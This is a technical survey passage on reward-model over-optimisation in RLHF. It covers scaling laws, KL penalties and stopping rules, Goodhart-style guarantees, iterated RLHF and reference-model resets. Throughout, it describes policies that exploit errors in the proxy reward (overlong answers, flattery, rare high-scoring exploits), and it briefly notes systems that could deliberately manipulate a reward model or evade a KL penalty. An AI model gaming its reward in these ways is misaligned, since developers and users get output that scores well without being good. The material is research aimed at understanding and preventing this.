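A fall requires errors that grow as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. In the paper's example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy will then write answers longer than any the labellers saw. The team had seen this in other InstructGPT experiments, where optimised policies wrote very long answers to questions that called for short ones. They attribute b mainly to such failures outside the training data, and they attribute the gap between a and the slope of the proxy score to noise.

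A reader of the forum post on *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* doubted that the two effects separate so neatly. One of the researchers replied that noise meeting the stated assumptions can be separated, but agreed that the rest is blurry.

### Bigger reward models, more data, bigger policies

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores, which began to fall at a higher KL. For reinforcement learning, a single value of a could fit every proxy size, with only b falling as the proxy grew. Because the KL at the peak depends on the exponential of a/b, a modest fall in b raises it considerably. If a/b rises from 2 to 3, the KL at the peak grows 7.4-fold for reinforcement learning, compared with 2.25-fold for best-of-n.

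With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, new data helped, but repeated passes over the same data barely did. Random guessing gives a validation loss of log 2, or 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, four passes through the same 2,000 gave 0.684, and one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. There was also weak evidence that two proxies with the same validation loss withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on. If this is correct, developers could estimate how far a reward model can be pushed without first training a policy against it.

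Policy size had little effect on when over-optimisation began, although a more capable policy might be expected to find a reward model's errors sooner. The team compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started from a higher gold score and gained less, but both reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL and showed almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. A KL limit found with a small policy might therefore carry over to a larger one trained against the same reward model, though two sizes are limited evidence. The researchers also warn that their curves may not hold for systems that, unlike theirs, are capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

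As in the summarisation experiments, PPO used more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. Best-of-n only selects among the starting model's responses, so its KL grows with the logarithm of n. Each PPO update builds on the previous one, and without a penalty the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. When the team plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO eventually reached a higher peak. KL counts every change in the policy, including changes that affect neither score. For example, always writing "large" where the starting model wrote "big" would increase KL without making the policy better or worse.

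### A KL penalty that acts like early stopping

All the reinforcement-learning results so far come from runs without a KL penalty (β = 0). In a separate experiment, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, the team tried a range of penalties and plotted gold reward against KL for each run. Runs with a strong penalty settled at a lower KL than runs with a weak one, but at any given KL the gold reward was about the same as without a penalty. Stopping an unpenalised run at the same KL would therefore have given about as good a policy, as measured by gold reward.

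At the same KL, penalised runs had higher proxy rewards than unpenalised ones, so the gap between proxy and gold rewards was wider. This is expected, since the exact solution to the penalised objective has the highest proxy reward possible at its KL. The extra proxy reward did not improve quality, so a developer who chose the penalised run for its higher proxy reward per nat would gain nothing.

In the forum discussion, one reader pointed out that the KL penalty and early stopping must therefore produce different policies that the gold model rates equally. The reader also argued that this equivalence should break down as proxies improve, because a policy can't score much higher on a proxy close to the gold model without also scoring higher on the gold model. One of the researchers had no firm explanation but guessed that penalised runs take many more steps to reach the same KL, and that the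 policy uses the extra steps to exploit the proxy further. Another reader asked for the KL divergence between a penalised policy and an early-stopped one, which would have shown how similar they were, but the team did not have the figure.

The paper describes this result as possibly very sensitive to hyperparameters, and the researchers were less confident in it than in the rest of the paper. They reported that it had not appeared in some other settings, although it had appeared again in other environments. Their "unpenalised" runs were also partly restrained, because PPO's clipping slows the drift from the starting policy. The experiment does undercut the idea that a KL penalty steers a policy towards better answers at a given distance from the starting policy. It does not settle whether a penalty can be sufficient in principle, which would need a proof.

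### How much KL a dataset can support

The team had varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad and colleagues derived one in September 2026 from a simplified model of the problem. There is a large stock of possible responses, and each has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (here σ is not the logistic function). Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The developers have M comparisons between pairs of responses, and they chose the pairs without knowing the rewards. The base policy picks relevant responses without regard to reward. If the trained policy may spend at most K nats of KL, then its average gain in true reward over the base policy satisfies

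gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof holds however the policy uses the comparisons, so no reward model or algorithm can beat the limit in this setting. The proof has two parts, one for K and one for M.

The half about K rests on a general inequality for how far an average can move when a distribution shifts by K nats. With normally distributed rewards, it gives

gain ≤ K/t + t·σ²/2

for every positive number t. A small t makes the first term large and a large t the second. The best choice is t = √(2K)/σ, which makes the right-hand side σ√(2K). The same expression described proxy reward in Anthropic's runs, but here it limits the true reward.

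The half about M is a matter of counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average 2pM of these are relevant to any one prompt. The data contain no information about the remaining responses, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. At best, then, the policy finds the top response among roughly 2pM candidates. The highest of m draws from a normal distribution lies on average no more than σ√(2·log m) above the mean. (The extra 1 in the formula allows for settling for an average response.)

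The lower of the two limits applies, and they are equal when K = log(1 + 2pM). Aouad and colleagues therefore advise that the KL budget grow with log(pM). A smaller budget misses some of the possible improvement, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

| pM | KL at which the limits meet | Ceiling on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.6 nats | 3.9σ |
| 1,000,000 | 14.5 nats | 5.4σ |

With a thousand times more data, the KL budget nearly doubles, from 7.6 to 14.5 nats, but the ceiling rises by only about 38% because it grows with the square root of the KL budget. Best-of-n would need more than 5 million samples per prompt to reach 14.5 nats.

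These figures are illustrative and unsuitable as settings. Nobody can measure p, which Aouad and colleagues describe as a stylised stand-in for how well preference data carry over between prompts. Their model also rules out the main reason for training a reward model, which is to score responses that nobody has compared.

The theorem doesn't imply a decline in true reward either. To show that the limit is nearly attainable, Aouad and colleagues construct an ideal proxy, which scores each response by its expected true reward given the comparisons. With this proxy, any policy's average true reward equals its average proxy reward, so using more KL than the data can support is wasteful but harmless. Quality falls in real runs because their reward models are worse than this ideal. The warning against a larger KL budget is therefore reasonable, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

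### Testing the data law

Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxy models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter model, and formed 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192 (about 8 nats), and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

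For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80% for a line in √M and 57% for a line in M, so the returns to data clearly diminish fast. The evidence for taking the square root of log M is weaker, because a line in log M explained 99.0%. The two curves are hard to tell apart because log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, the larger proxies favoured the square root by a small but statistically significant margin. Noise that reversed about a third of the labels made the fits worse but did not change the pattern.

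The team also tried policy tilting, which approximates the exact solution of the RLHF objective by reweighting the 8,192 sampled responses according to their proxy scores, and got similar results. Neither method trains a policy, so the law remains untested on a reinforcement-learning run, where PPO consumes KL quite differently. The fits also cover only the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs, so the advice on setting K still rests on the theory. The researchers used the gold scores to locate each peak, and a developer working with human preferences would not have those scores.

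### Retraining the reward model along the way

Collecting more comparisons between the SFT model's responses may not help once the policy has moved away from them. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when a reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, training finds the fit with the smallest error on the SFT model's responses. That fit is generally not the best one for a later policy's responses, even with unlimited data.

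One remedy is to retrain the reward model periodically on the old comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to write. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the SFT model to produce each response in a pair, that pair counts 100 times as much. This method needs no new labels and beat standard PPO on a summarisation task and a chatbot task. But as the policy drifts, a few pairs dominate the training, and reweighting can't supply information about responses that are missing from the data.

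The more common remedy is iterated RLHF, the cycle of new comparisons, retraining and further optimisation that Anthropic used for its assistants. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* includes a prediction for it. Suppose that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k, the total gold reward is

R = d·(a − b·log d + b·log k)

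which is b·d·log k more than a single round over the same distance would give. Setting the slope to zero again shows that both the distance at the peak and the gain there grow k-fold. Ten rounds would bring ten times the improvement. The researchers expected this to fail beyond some number of rounds and left the test to others.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran such a test on a small scale, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters and a 410-million-parameter policy. In each of four rounds, they collected simulated preferences on 1,000 instructions and trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty.

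Retraining reduced the decline in gold score, but some over-optimisation remained under every variant. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy passed a KL of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the SFT model kept positive gold scores even at high KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed. For most variants, the gains flattened after three rounds, falling far short of growth in proportion to k.

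Training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds worked best. Part of the benefit must come from having more data, because by the fourth round this reward model was trained on four times as much data as in the first round. Using newer data also helped, since reward models trained only on the latest round, with no more data than in the first, also prevented the collapse. Averaging the scores or weights of reward models from different rounds did not clearly improve on using the latest one. Combining scores helped more when the proxy reward models were larger.

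Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining a reward model on the policy's own output can also reinforce the reward model's errors, because a policy that exploits an error shapes the data for the next reward model. In their small simulations, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. They propose adding a penalty on responses that would shift the next reward model in the policy's favour, and report that it prevented the problem in a 1-billion-parameter language model. Their analysis assumes a reward model trained only on the current policy's responses. Keeping the older comparisons, as Wolf and colleagues did in their best variant, may offer some protection.

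The starting point of each round also made a large difference. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by restarting from the SFT model every time, which discards the previous policy and keeps only the improved reward model. The formula for k rounds instead assumes that each round continues from the previous round's final policy. When they did this, the policy over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting and final weights gave steady improvement on average, but runs that had over-optimised badly still did not recover. The formula also assumes short rounds that end before quality falls, whereas these rounds ran for a fixed 6,000 steps. A developer who builds on the previous policy therefore still has to stop each round before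 quality falls.

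## What a KL penalty or a stopping rule can guarantee

In the experiments so far, researchers located the peak in quality with human judges or a gold reward model. A developer who has neither during a run would need a mathematical guarantee that quality won't fall before some recognisable point. Such guarantees exist for stopping rules, KL penalties and related methods, but they all rely on assumptions about the errors in the proxy reward that developers often can't check.

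### Policies as points, rewards as directions

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the decline geometrically. They study small simulated environments, in which an agent moves between a limited number of states by choosing actions. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These visit frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the policy's total reward is

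total reward = sum over all states and actions of (frequency × reward)

Because the sum is linear, each reward function corresponds to a direction in which the reward rises fastest. The points for all possible policies fill a polytope, which is a solid with flat faces. Its corners represent policies that never choose at random.

In the earlier example with three responses, the language model answers one prompt and so makes a single choice. The frequencies are therefore the response probabilities, and the polytope is a triangle with corners "always A", "always B" and "always C". For A, B and C, the proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2, the true values are 0, 1 and 0.5, and the policy's starting probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

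Inside the triangle, the steepest way to raise the proxy is to move probability from A to C and leave B alone. This also raises the true value. When A's probability reaches zero, the policy is on the edge of the triangle, with B at 0.3, C at 0.7 and a true value of 0.65. The proxy can now rise only if the policy slides along the edge from B to C, which lowers the true value to 0.5 at the corner. (The KL-penalised solutions peaked at only 0.57, because they start taking probability from B before A's has run out.)

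The same thing happens in larger polytopes. If the proxy and true reward directions are less than 90 degrees apart, following the proxy raises both rewards until the path meets a face. The path then follows the direction along that face that raises the proxy fastest, which may be more than 90 degrees from the true reward direction. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy direction, so the risk that the true reward will fall grows as training continues.

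To see how common declines are, the team generated grid worlds, cliff walks, trees and random environments. In each one they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two into ten proxies at increasing distances from the true reward. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments. Declines were larger and began earlier with more distant proxies. The number of states made no significant difference. The 19.3% depends on how the team sampled environments and rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often true reward declines when training language models.

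### Stopping before the worst case

Suppose the trainer knows that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, and that the next training step makes an angle φ with the proxy. In the worst case, the proxy lies between the step and the true reward, so the angle between those two is φ + θ. A step raises a reward only if the angle between them is below 90 degrees, so this step is guaranteed to raise the true reward only if φ + θ is below 90 degrees.

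The trainer can calculate φ without knowing the true reward, because cos φ equals the proxy gain per unit of distance moved, divided by the highest possible rate. Under the theorem by Karwowski and colleagues, the trainer should therefore stop when this ratio falls below sin θ.

Let θ be 30 degrees, and let three successive steps make angles of 20, 45 and 65 degrees with the proxy. Adding θ gives 50, 75 and 95 degrees. The last exceeds 90, so training stops before the third step. Equivalently, the ratios are 0.94, 0.71 and 0.42, and the last is below sin 30° = 0.5. In the worst case, the third step would have slightly lowered the true reward. But if the true reward lay 30 degrees on the other side of the proxy, it would be 35 degrees from the step, and stopping would miss a gain at 82% of the maximum rate.

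The theorem assumes that θ is a valid upper bound. It also assumes that the proxy gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking, but only to show that the stopping point has the best worst case of any point on the path. If this second assumption fails, training may stop too soon, but the true reward still doesn't fall.

In the three-response example, the true reward and the edge from B to C are each exactly 60 degrees from the proxy. These angles sum to 120 degrees, so training stops when it reaches the edge, at the best point on the path. A trainer who believed θ was 25 degrees would have continued to the corner.

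When Karwowski and colleagues applied the rule in their simulated environments, it prevented every decline but also reduced the true reward achieved. The average loss ranged from 10% in random environments to 44% in cliff walks. Losses varied widely between runs. The median in random environments was about 0.1%, while the worst runs in every type of environment lost almost all of the reward. Most runs would not have declined without the rule, so it makes sense mainly where avoiding a decline matters more than average performance.

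### From small environments to language models

The main obstacle for language models is that nobody knows θ. If the trainer's bound on θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too large, training stops earlier than necessary. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of preference data or from a limited number of expert judgements.

For language models, θ is also hard to interpret. With one prompt, cos θ is the correlation between proxy and true rewards across all possible responses, weighted equally. Nearly all possible strings of tokens are gibberish, so θ depends mostly on how the reward model scores text that the policy would never write. A developer who compares the two rewards on ordinary answers is therefore not measuring θ.

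The rule also requires the distance between successive policies' visit frequencies, which a developer could only estimate from samples, with some extra work and a lot of noise. PPO updates a neural network's weights, so its path through the polytope may only roughly follow the steepest path.

Karwowski and colleagues also outline a version of the stopping rule that resembles iterated RLHF. When the stopping condition is met, the trainer collects more information about the true reward, builds a better proxy with a smaller θ, and continues. They prove that this procedure reaches the best policy if θ eventually shrinks to zero, but the trainer still needs a valid bound in every round.

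### Why a rare, enormous error costs little KL

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error X, and find that what a KL penalty can guarantee depends on how quickly large errors become rare. The error is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential, as with a power law, and light-tailed otherwise, as with a normal distribution.

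Start with a reference model whose average error is zero, and choose a large threshold t. Raise the frequency of responses with an error above t to c/t, scaling down all other responses equally. Each favoured response adds an error of at least t, so the average error, and with it the proxy reward, rises by at least about c. Each favoured response has become (c/t)/P(X > t) times as likely, and little else has changed, so

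KL ≈ (c/t) · log[(c/t) / P(X > t)]

For a gain of at least 10 points (c = 10), the cost in nats is:

| P(X > t) for large t | t = 1,000 (1% of responses) | t = 1,000,000 (1 response in 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ (heavy) | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| e^(−t) (light) | 9.9 | 10 |
| standard normal (light) | 5,000 | 5,000,000 |

With the power law, the KL divergence needed for the same gain in proxy reward approaches zero as the errors get rarer and larger. Since c can be any number, no value of β rules out such policies. The policy in the top right cell behaves like the reference model in all but one response in 100,000, so true quality hardly changes. "Catastrophic" here means that optimisation doesn't improve true quality, though the outcome could be worse if the rare responses were harmful.

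When the reference model's rewards have a light tail, a limit on KL also limits the gain in proxy reward. Some ways of gaining 10 points use less KL than the ones in the table, but for a normal distribution even the most efficient requires 50 nats. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that the gain is at most a constant times √KL when the tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. This bound applies only to the proxy reward, so true quality could still fall.

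The positive result of Kwa and colleagues assumes that the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and that quality has no upper limit. Under these assumptions, the true quality of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. Weakening the penalty far enough therefore always brings further gains, so there is no over-optimisation for the penalty to prevent.

The heavy-tailed result shows that bad policies with a low KL exist, but not that training would find them. PPO learns only from responses it samples, and it would practically never sample one with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both keep growing. They are more worried about methods that hold KL at a target, like the controller Ziegler and colleagues used. They argue that once the proxy reward is large, using KL to improve ordinary answers raises the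 proxy reward less than using it on rare extreme errors.

A trainer can remove the heavy tail by capping the reward. Capping is harmless if very high scores carry no real information, but it can distort the goal where extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system that would ignore huge gains and losses.

A KL penalty also depends on a trustworthy reference model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the penalty becomes unreliable for an advanced agent when the reference model only predicts what a trusted policy would do, because the agent can stay close to the predictor without staying close to the trusted policy. They say current systems are too weak to show exactly this failure, but they found signs of it when fine-tuning a language model.

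### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each of two reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked approximately normally distributed for Pythia on random strings and for Starling on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

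Sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so the team also searched directly for strings that Starling would score highly. The best scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. A policy that produced this string 1% of the time would diverge from the Llama model by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 points, unlike the low-divergence exploit in the table. But the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings, and the team measured the tail of the whole score, not of the error alone. The light tail they found therefore only suggests that the error is light-tailed too.

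If these reward models are typical, heavy tails don't explain the declines in the experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Kwa and colleagues suspect the error depends on true quality, although they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails. A KL penalty may not help when the error depends on quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the penalty didn't improve gold reward at a given KL, and in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 all failed to prevent reward hacking.

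### When errors depend on quality

In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, a small dependence between error and true quality is enough to break the positive result. True quality follows a standard normal distribution. Responses within one standard deviation of average quality receive normal errors with a variance of 4, and all others receive the correct score. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But the very highest scores go almost entirely to middling responses with large errors, so the true quality of the top-scoring responses can't keep rising.

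El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had separately shown that the tail of the error determines whether over-optimisation is merely useless or actually harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, then dropped the assumption of independence. They model optimisation as selecting responses with ever higher proxy scores. If quality and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, the average quality of responses scoring above a high threshold m is about

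m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Quality provably keeps rising if a is greater than b, whatever the covariance c. The formula's sign depends only on a + c, the covariance between quality and the proxy score. A normally distributed proxy that starts out positively correlated with quality therefore remains useful. Quality can rise and then fall only if its dependence on the proxy is less regular.

Their heavy-tailed example has a worse outcome than any in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Large errors are more common among poor responses, so selecting for the proxy drives true quality down to its minimum rather than just back to its starting level. In this example, quality falls faster when the power-law tail is lighter. A trainer would therefore need to know which responses receive the large errors as well as how heavy the tail is.

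### Guarantees from a correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, require something easier to estimate, the correlation r between proxy and true rewards on the reference model's own responses. Their guarantee replaces KL with the χ² divergence, which averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

χ² = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − 1

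If s is the standard deviation of each reward under the reference model, then

true gain ≥ (s_true / r) · [proxy gain / s_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

The policy must not produce anything to which the reference gives zero probability. In the three-response example r is 0.65, and the formula gives the following minimum gains for the policies in the earlier table:

| β | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
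|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The guaranteed gain rises and falls much like the actual gain, so a trainer who knew r could stop when the guaranteed gain peaks and lose almost none of the actual gain. The χ² divergence also reveals the heavy-tailed exploit, since it is about 100 million for the policy that gained 10 points at a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats.

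Laidlaw and colleagues compared KL and χ² penalties in RLHF, using a larger reward model to supply the true reward. The reference model scored 16.37, and the model trained without a penalty scored 9.16. The best KL penalty reached 16.81 and the best χ² penalty 16.94. The χ² advantage was small, but its results also varied less between runs. They chose the strength of both penalties by true reward, which a developer couldn't do.

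Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy against the worst possible true reward among those that have correlation r with the proxy. This gives a tighter bound. In the three-response example, the bound equals the actual gain because only two reward functions fit the known correlation, mean and spread, and the true reward is the worse of the two. With a real language model, far more reward functions would fit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r, so they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, which was 0.4 for RLHF.

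A developer could estimate r by having people rate a sample of the reference model's answers, although any biases in the ratings would affect the estimate. The χ² divergence is harder to estimate because responses that the reference almost never produces can dominate it. Liu and colleagues found that the network the earlier method used to estimate it was undertrained, and that policies still reached regions the reference never visited.

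### Knowing how wrong the reward can be

Developers routinely measure a reward model's error on held-out data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret, meaning a small gap between the trained policy and the best possible one. But no fixed level of error is low enough in every case, because training can move the policy to responses that the test data hardly covered. The paper finds similar problems when training includes the kind of regularisation used in RLHF.

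Another approach assumes that the true rewards for each prompt lie within a total distance δ of the proxy's. Maximising the worst-case reward under this assumption can be too cautious, so Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, minimise the worst-case regret instead. Their method adds a bonus to the reward in GRPO and uses no explicit KL penalty. Its gold reward peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for ordinary GRPO, 1.20 for PPO and 0.79 for maximising the worst-case reward. The trainer must still choose δ, and finding each peak required a gold reward model.

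*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves more generally that limiting an agent's capabilities can make an imperfect proxy useful. No matter how little information proxies carry about the true reward, some combination of proxy and capability limit gives better results than the status quo. The theorem doesn't identify the limit.

Trainers can also collect the missing knowledge before optimising. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) use a small number of expert labels to correct an automated judge. Labelling the base model's ordinary answers usually misses the judge's rare errors that training will exploit. They therefore sample answers from a distribution that covers the policies training might plausibly produce, which gives more weight to unlikely answers.

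In a simplified model from Dandapanthula and colleagues, the judge overrates 1,000 bad responses, which the base model produces 0.1% of the time in total. With their sampling method, about 20,000 labels are enough to find and correct all of them with 95% confidence. If the labelled answers were instead sampled from the base model, even 1.8 million labels would leave about 165 of the bad responses uncorrected, and sufficiently strong optimisation would then concentrate on those. Their method also reduced reward hacking in experiments on clinical notes and on flattery. Its guarantee assumes that the true reward is within a certain distance of the judge's, which they say trainers typically can't verify.

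## Resetting the reference model and penalising the gradient norm

In 2025, several developers dropped the KL penalty when using reinforcement learning to train models to reason through problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions with known solutions and code with test cases. Others kept the penalty, mainly to stabilise training, and some of them began updating the reference model during the run.

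### Rewards that a program can check

Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University argue in *DAPO* (2025) that the penalty suits RLHF, which aims to adjust a model's behaviour without taking it far from where it started. They considered the penalty unnecessary for a model learning to write long chains of reasoning, because such a model may change a great deal. The Allen Institute for AI says in *Olmo 3* (2025) that it left the penalty out because the policy can change more freely without it and because removing it did not cause over-optimisation or unstable training. *GLM-4.5* (2025) also reports leaving the penalty out but does not explain why.

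The penalty hinders training that requires large changes to the policy. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that it can be removed safely when a rule-based verifier supplies the reward. The penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which a reward model is accurate. A rule-based verifier doesn't need this protection, because it compares the final answer with a stored solution and is equally reliable however unusual the preceding text is. In the three-response example, a program that checked C against a known answer would not have overrated it. Dropping the penalty also saves memory and computing time, because trainers no longer have to run the reference model.

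Even a rule-based verifier has to parse the answer correctly, so *DAPO* rewrote its maths problems to make every answer an integer. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new answer was a + b + c. The reward was 1 for a match and −1 otherwise.

None of this applies when the reward comes from a model. Wang and colleagues ran PPO and GRPO against a learned reward model with no KL penalty. Gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 27 nats for PPO and 39 for GRPO, while the proxy reward kept rising. A model that only checks maths answers can fail too. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared verifiers during training by having GPT-4o score the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. A 1.5-billion-parameter verifier fine-tuned for the task had done well on fixed tests, but after about 450 training iterations its rewards diverged sharply from GPT-4o's,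 and the policy's accuracy fell until training collapsed. Rewards from a rule-based verifier and from a model without the fine-tuning stayed close to GPT-4o's.

Olmo 3 is a partial exception. About a fifth of its roughly 105,000 reinforcement-learning prompts were general chat, for which a language model scored the responses between 0 and 1. The team still saw no over-optimisation, and performance was still improving when it extended the 32-billion-parameter run from 750 to 2,300 steps. The checkable tasks may have limited how far the policy could over-optimise the judge's scores. Most of the benchmarks were also checkable tasks, so a decline confined to chat would have been hard to see.

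### Keeping the penalty for variety

In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a very small penalty (β = 0.0001) for moving away from the reference model. They were mainly worried about entropy collapse, in which the policy settles early on a narrow set of responses. GRPO is vulnerable to this because it compares responses within a group. If all 16 responses to a question earn the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that question. The penalty slows the narrowing if the reference model still writes varied responses. The team thought the case for removing the penalty applied mostly to models without supervised fine-tuning, whereas theirs could already write coherent reasoning.

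*DAPO* addresses the same problem by loosening the clipping. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the next round of sampling, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. Clipping therefore restricts unlikely tokens far more than likely ones. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 28% and leaves the lower one at 20%. In NVIDIA's comparison, a small KL penalty, looser clipping and an adaptive bonus for randomness all slowed the collapse, and the team used the first two together. Looser clipping and the bonus are therefore alternatives to the penalty when the only goal is to preserve variety.

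### Moving the reference model

In long runs with a fixed reference model, the policy's KL divergence from the reference grows as the policy improves. The KL penalty then comes to dominate the loss, and the updates shrink. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey first published in 2024 and since extended, this is why training on checkable answers stalls after a few hundred steps. The survey also covers NVIDIA's remedy, ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning).

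The remedy is a reference reset, in which the trainer replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and clears the optimiser's stored gradient history. The KL divergence drops to around zero, then grows again as the policy moves away from the new reference. OpenAI's 2019 adaptive controller changed β during the run but always measured the divergence from the same starting model.

The NVIDIA team reset the reference when validation scores fell sharply or stopped improving. Its first run ended with a sudden drop in scores on programming problems. After a reset, training with the same settings raised the validation scores again. Later resets coincided with other changes, including new data, a penalty for answers that failed to end properly and more samples per prompt, so it is unclear how much of the final improvement came from resetting. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek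 trained one of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning models with β = 0.001 and replaced the reference on a fixed schedule, every 400 steps.

In theory, resetting only weakens the penalty. Suppose each round of training reaches its exact optimum before the next reset. Write ∝ for "equal, after dividing by the sum over all responses". Then

π₁ ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β)

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) ∝ π_ref · exp(2r/β)

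and after i rounds

πᵢ ∝ π_ref · exp(i·r/β) = π_ref · exp(r/(β/i))

The last expression is the optimum of a single run with the original reference and a coefficient of β/i. In the three-response example, four rounds at β = 1 give the policy in the table's row for β = 0.25. The true value is 0.56 after the first and second rounds, 0.53 after the third and 0.51 after the fourth. The bound on total drift that Song and colleagues proved for RLHF also grows, from 2R/β to 2iR/β after i rounds.

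A weaker penalty may be desirable when a reliable verifier provides the reward, but with a learned reward model, the derivation suggests that repeated resets will eventually cause over-optimisation.

### Resets against a learned reward model

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested resets on Reddit summarisation in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human judges. In most experiments, they reset the reference model every 200 steps, whether or not the reward had levelled off. They also tried resetting the reference model in DPO, which Gorbatovski and colleagues had introduced as TR-DPO. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the gold model preferred the policy's summary to the reference summary.

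| | SFT model | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets improved GRPO by 8 to 16 percentage points on three of the models and made almost no difference on the largest Qwen model. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with resets outperformed the 2.8-billion-parameter one without them. Resets need many more training steps, which increases computing time. Rounds of 400 steps appeared to work even better, but the researchers found that they took too much computing time.

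For DPO, resets changed the win rate by less than two points in either direction. A reset returns every pair's margin to zero and its loss to log 2, so pairs that the policy has already learned get the same weight in the gradient as they did at the start. Ackermann and colleagues speculate that resets help GRPO by keeping the policy away from errors in the reward model, and that DPO gains little because it has no reward model to exploit.

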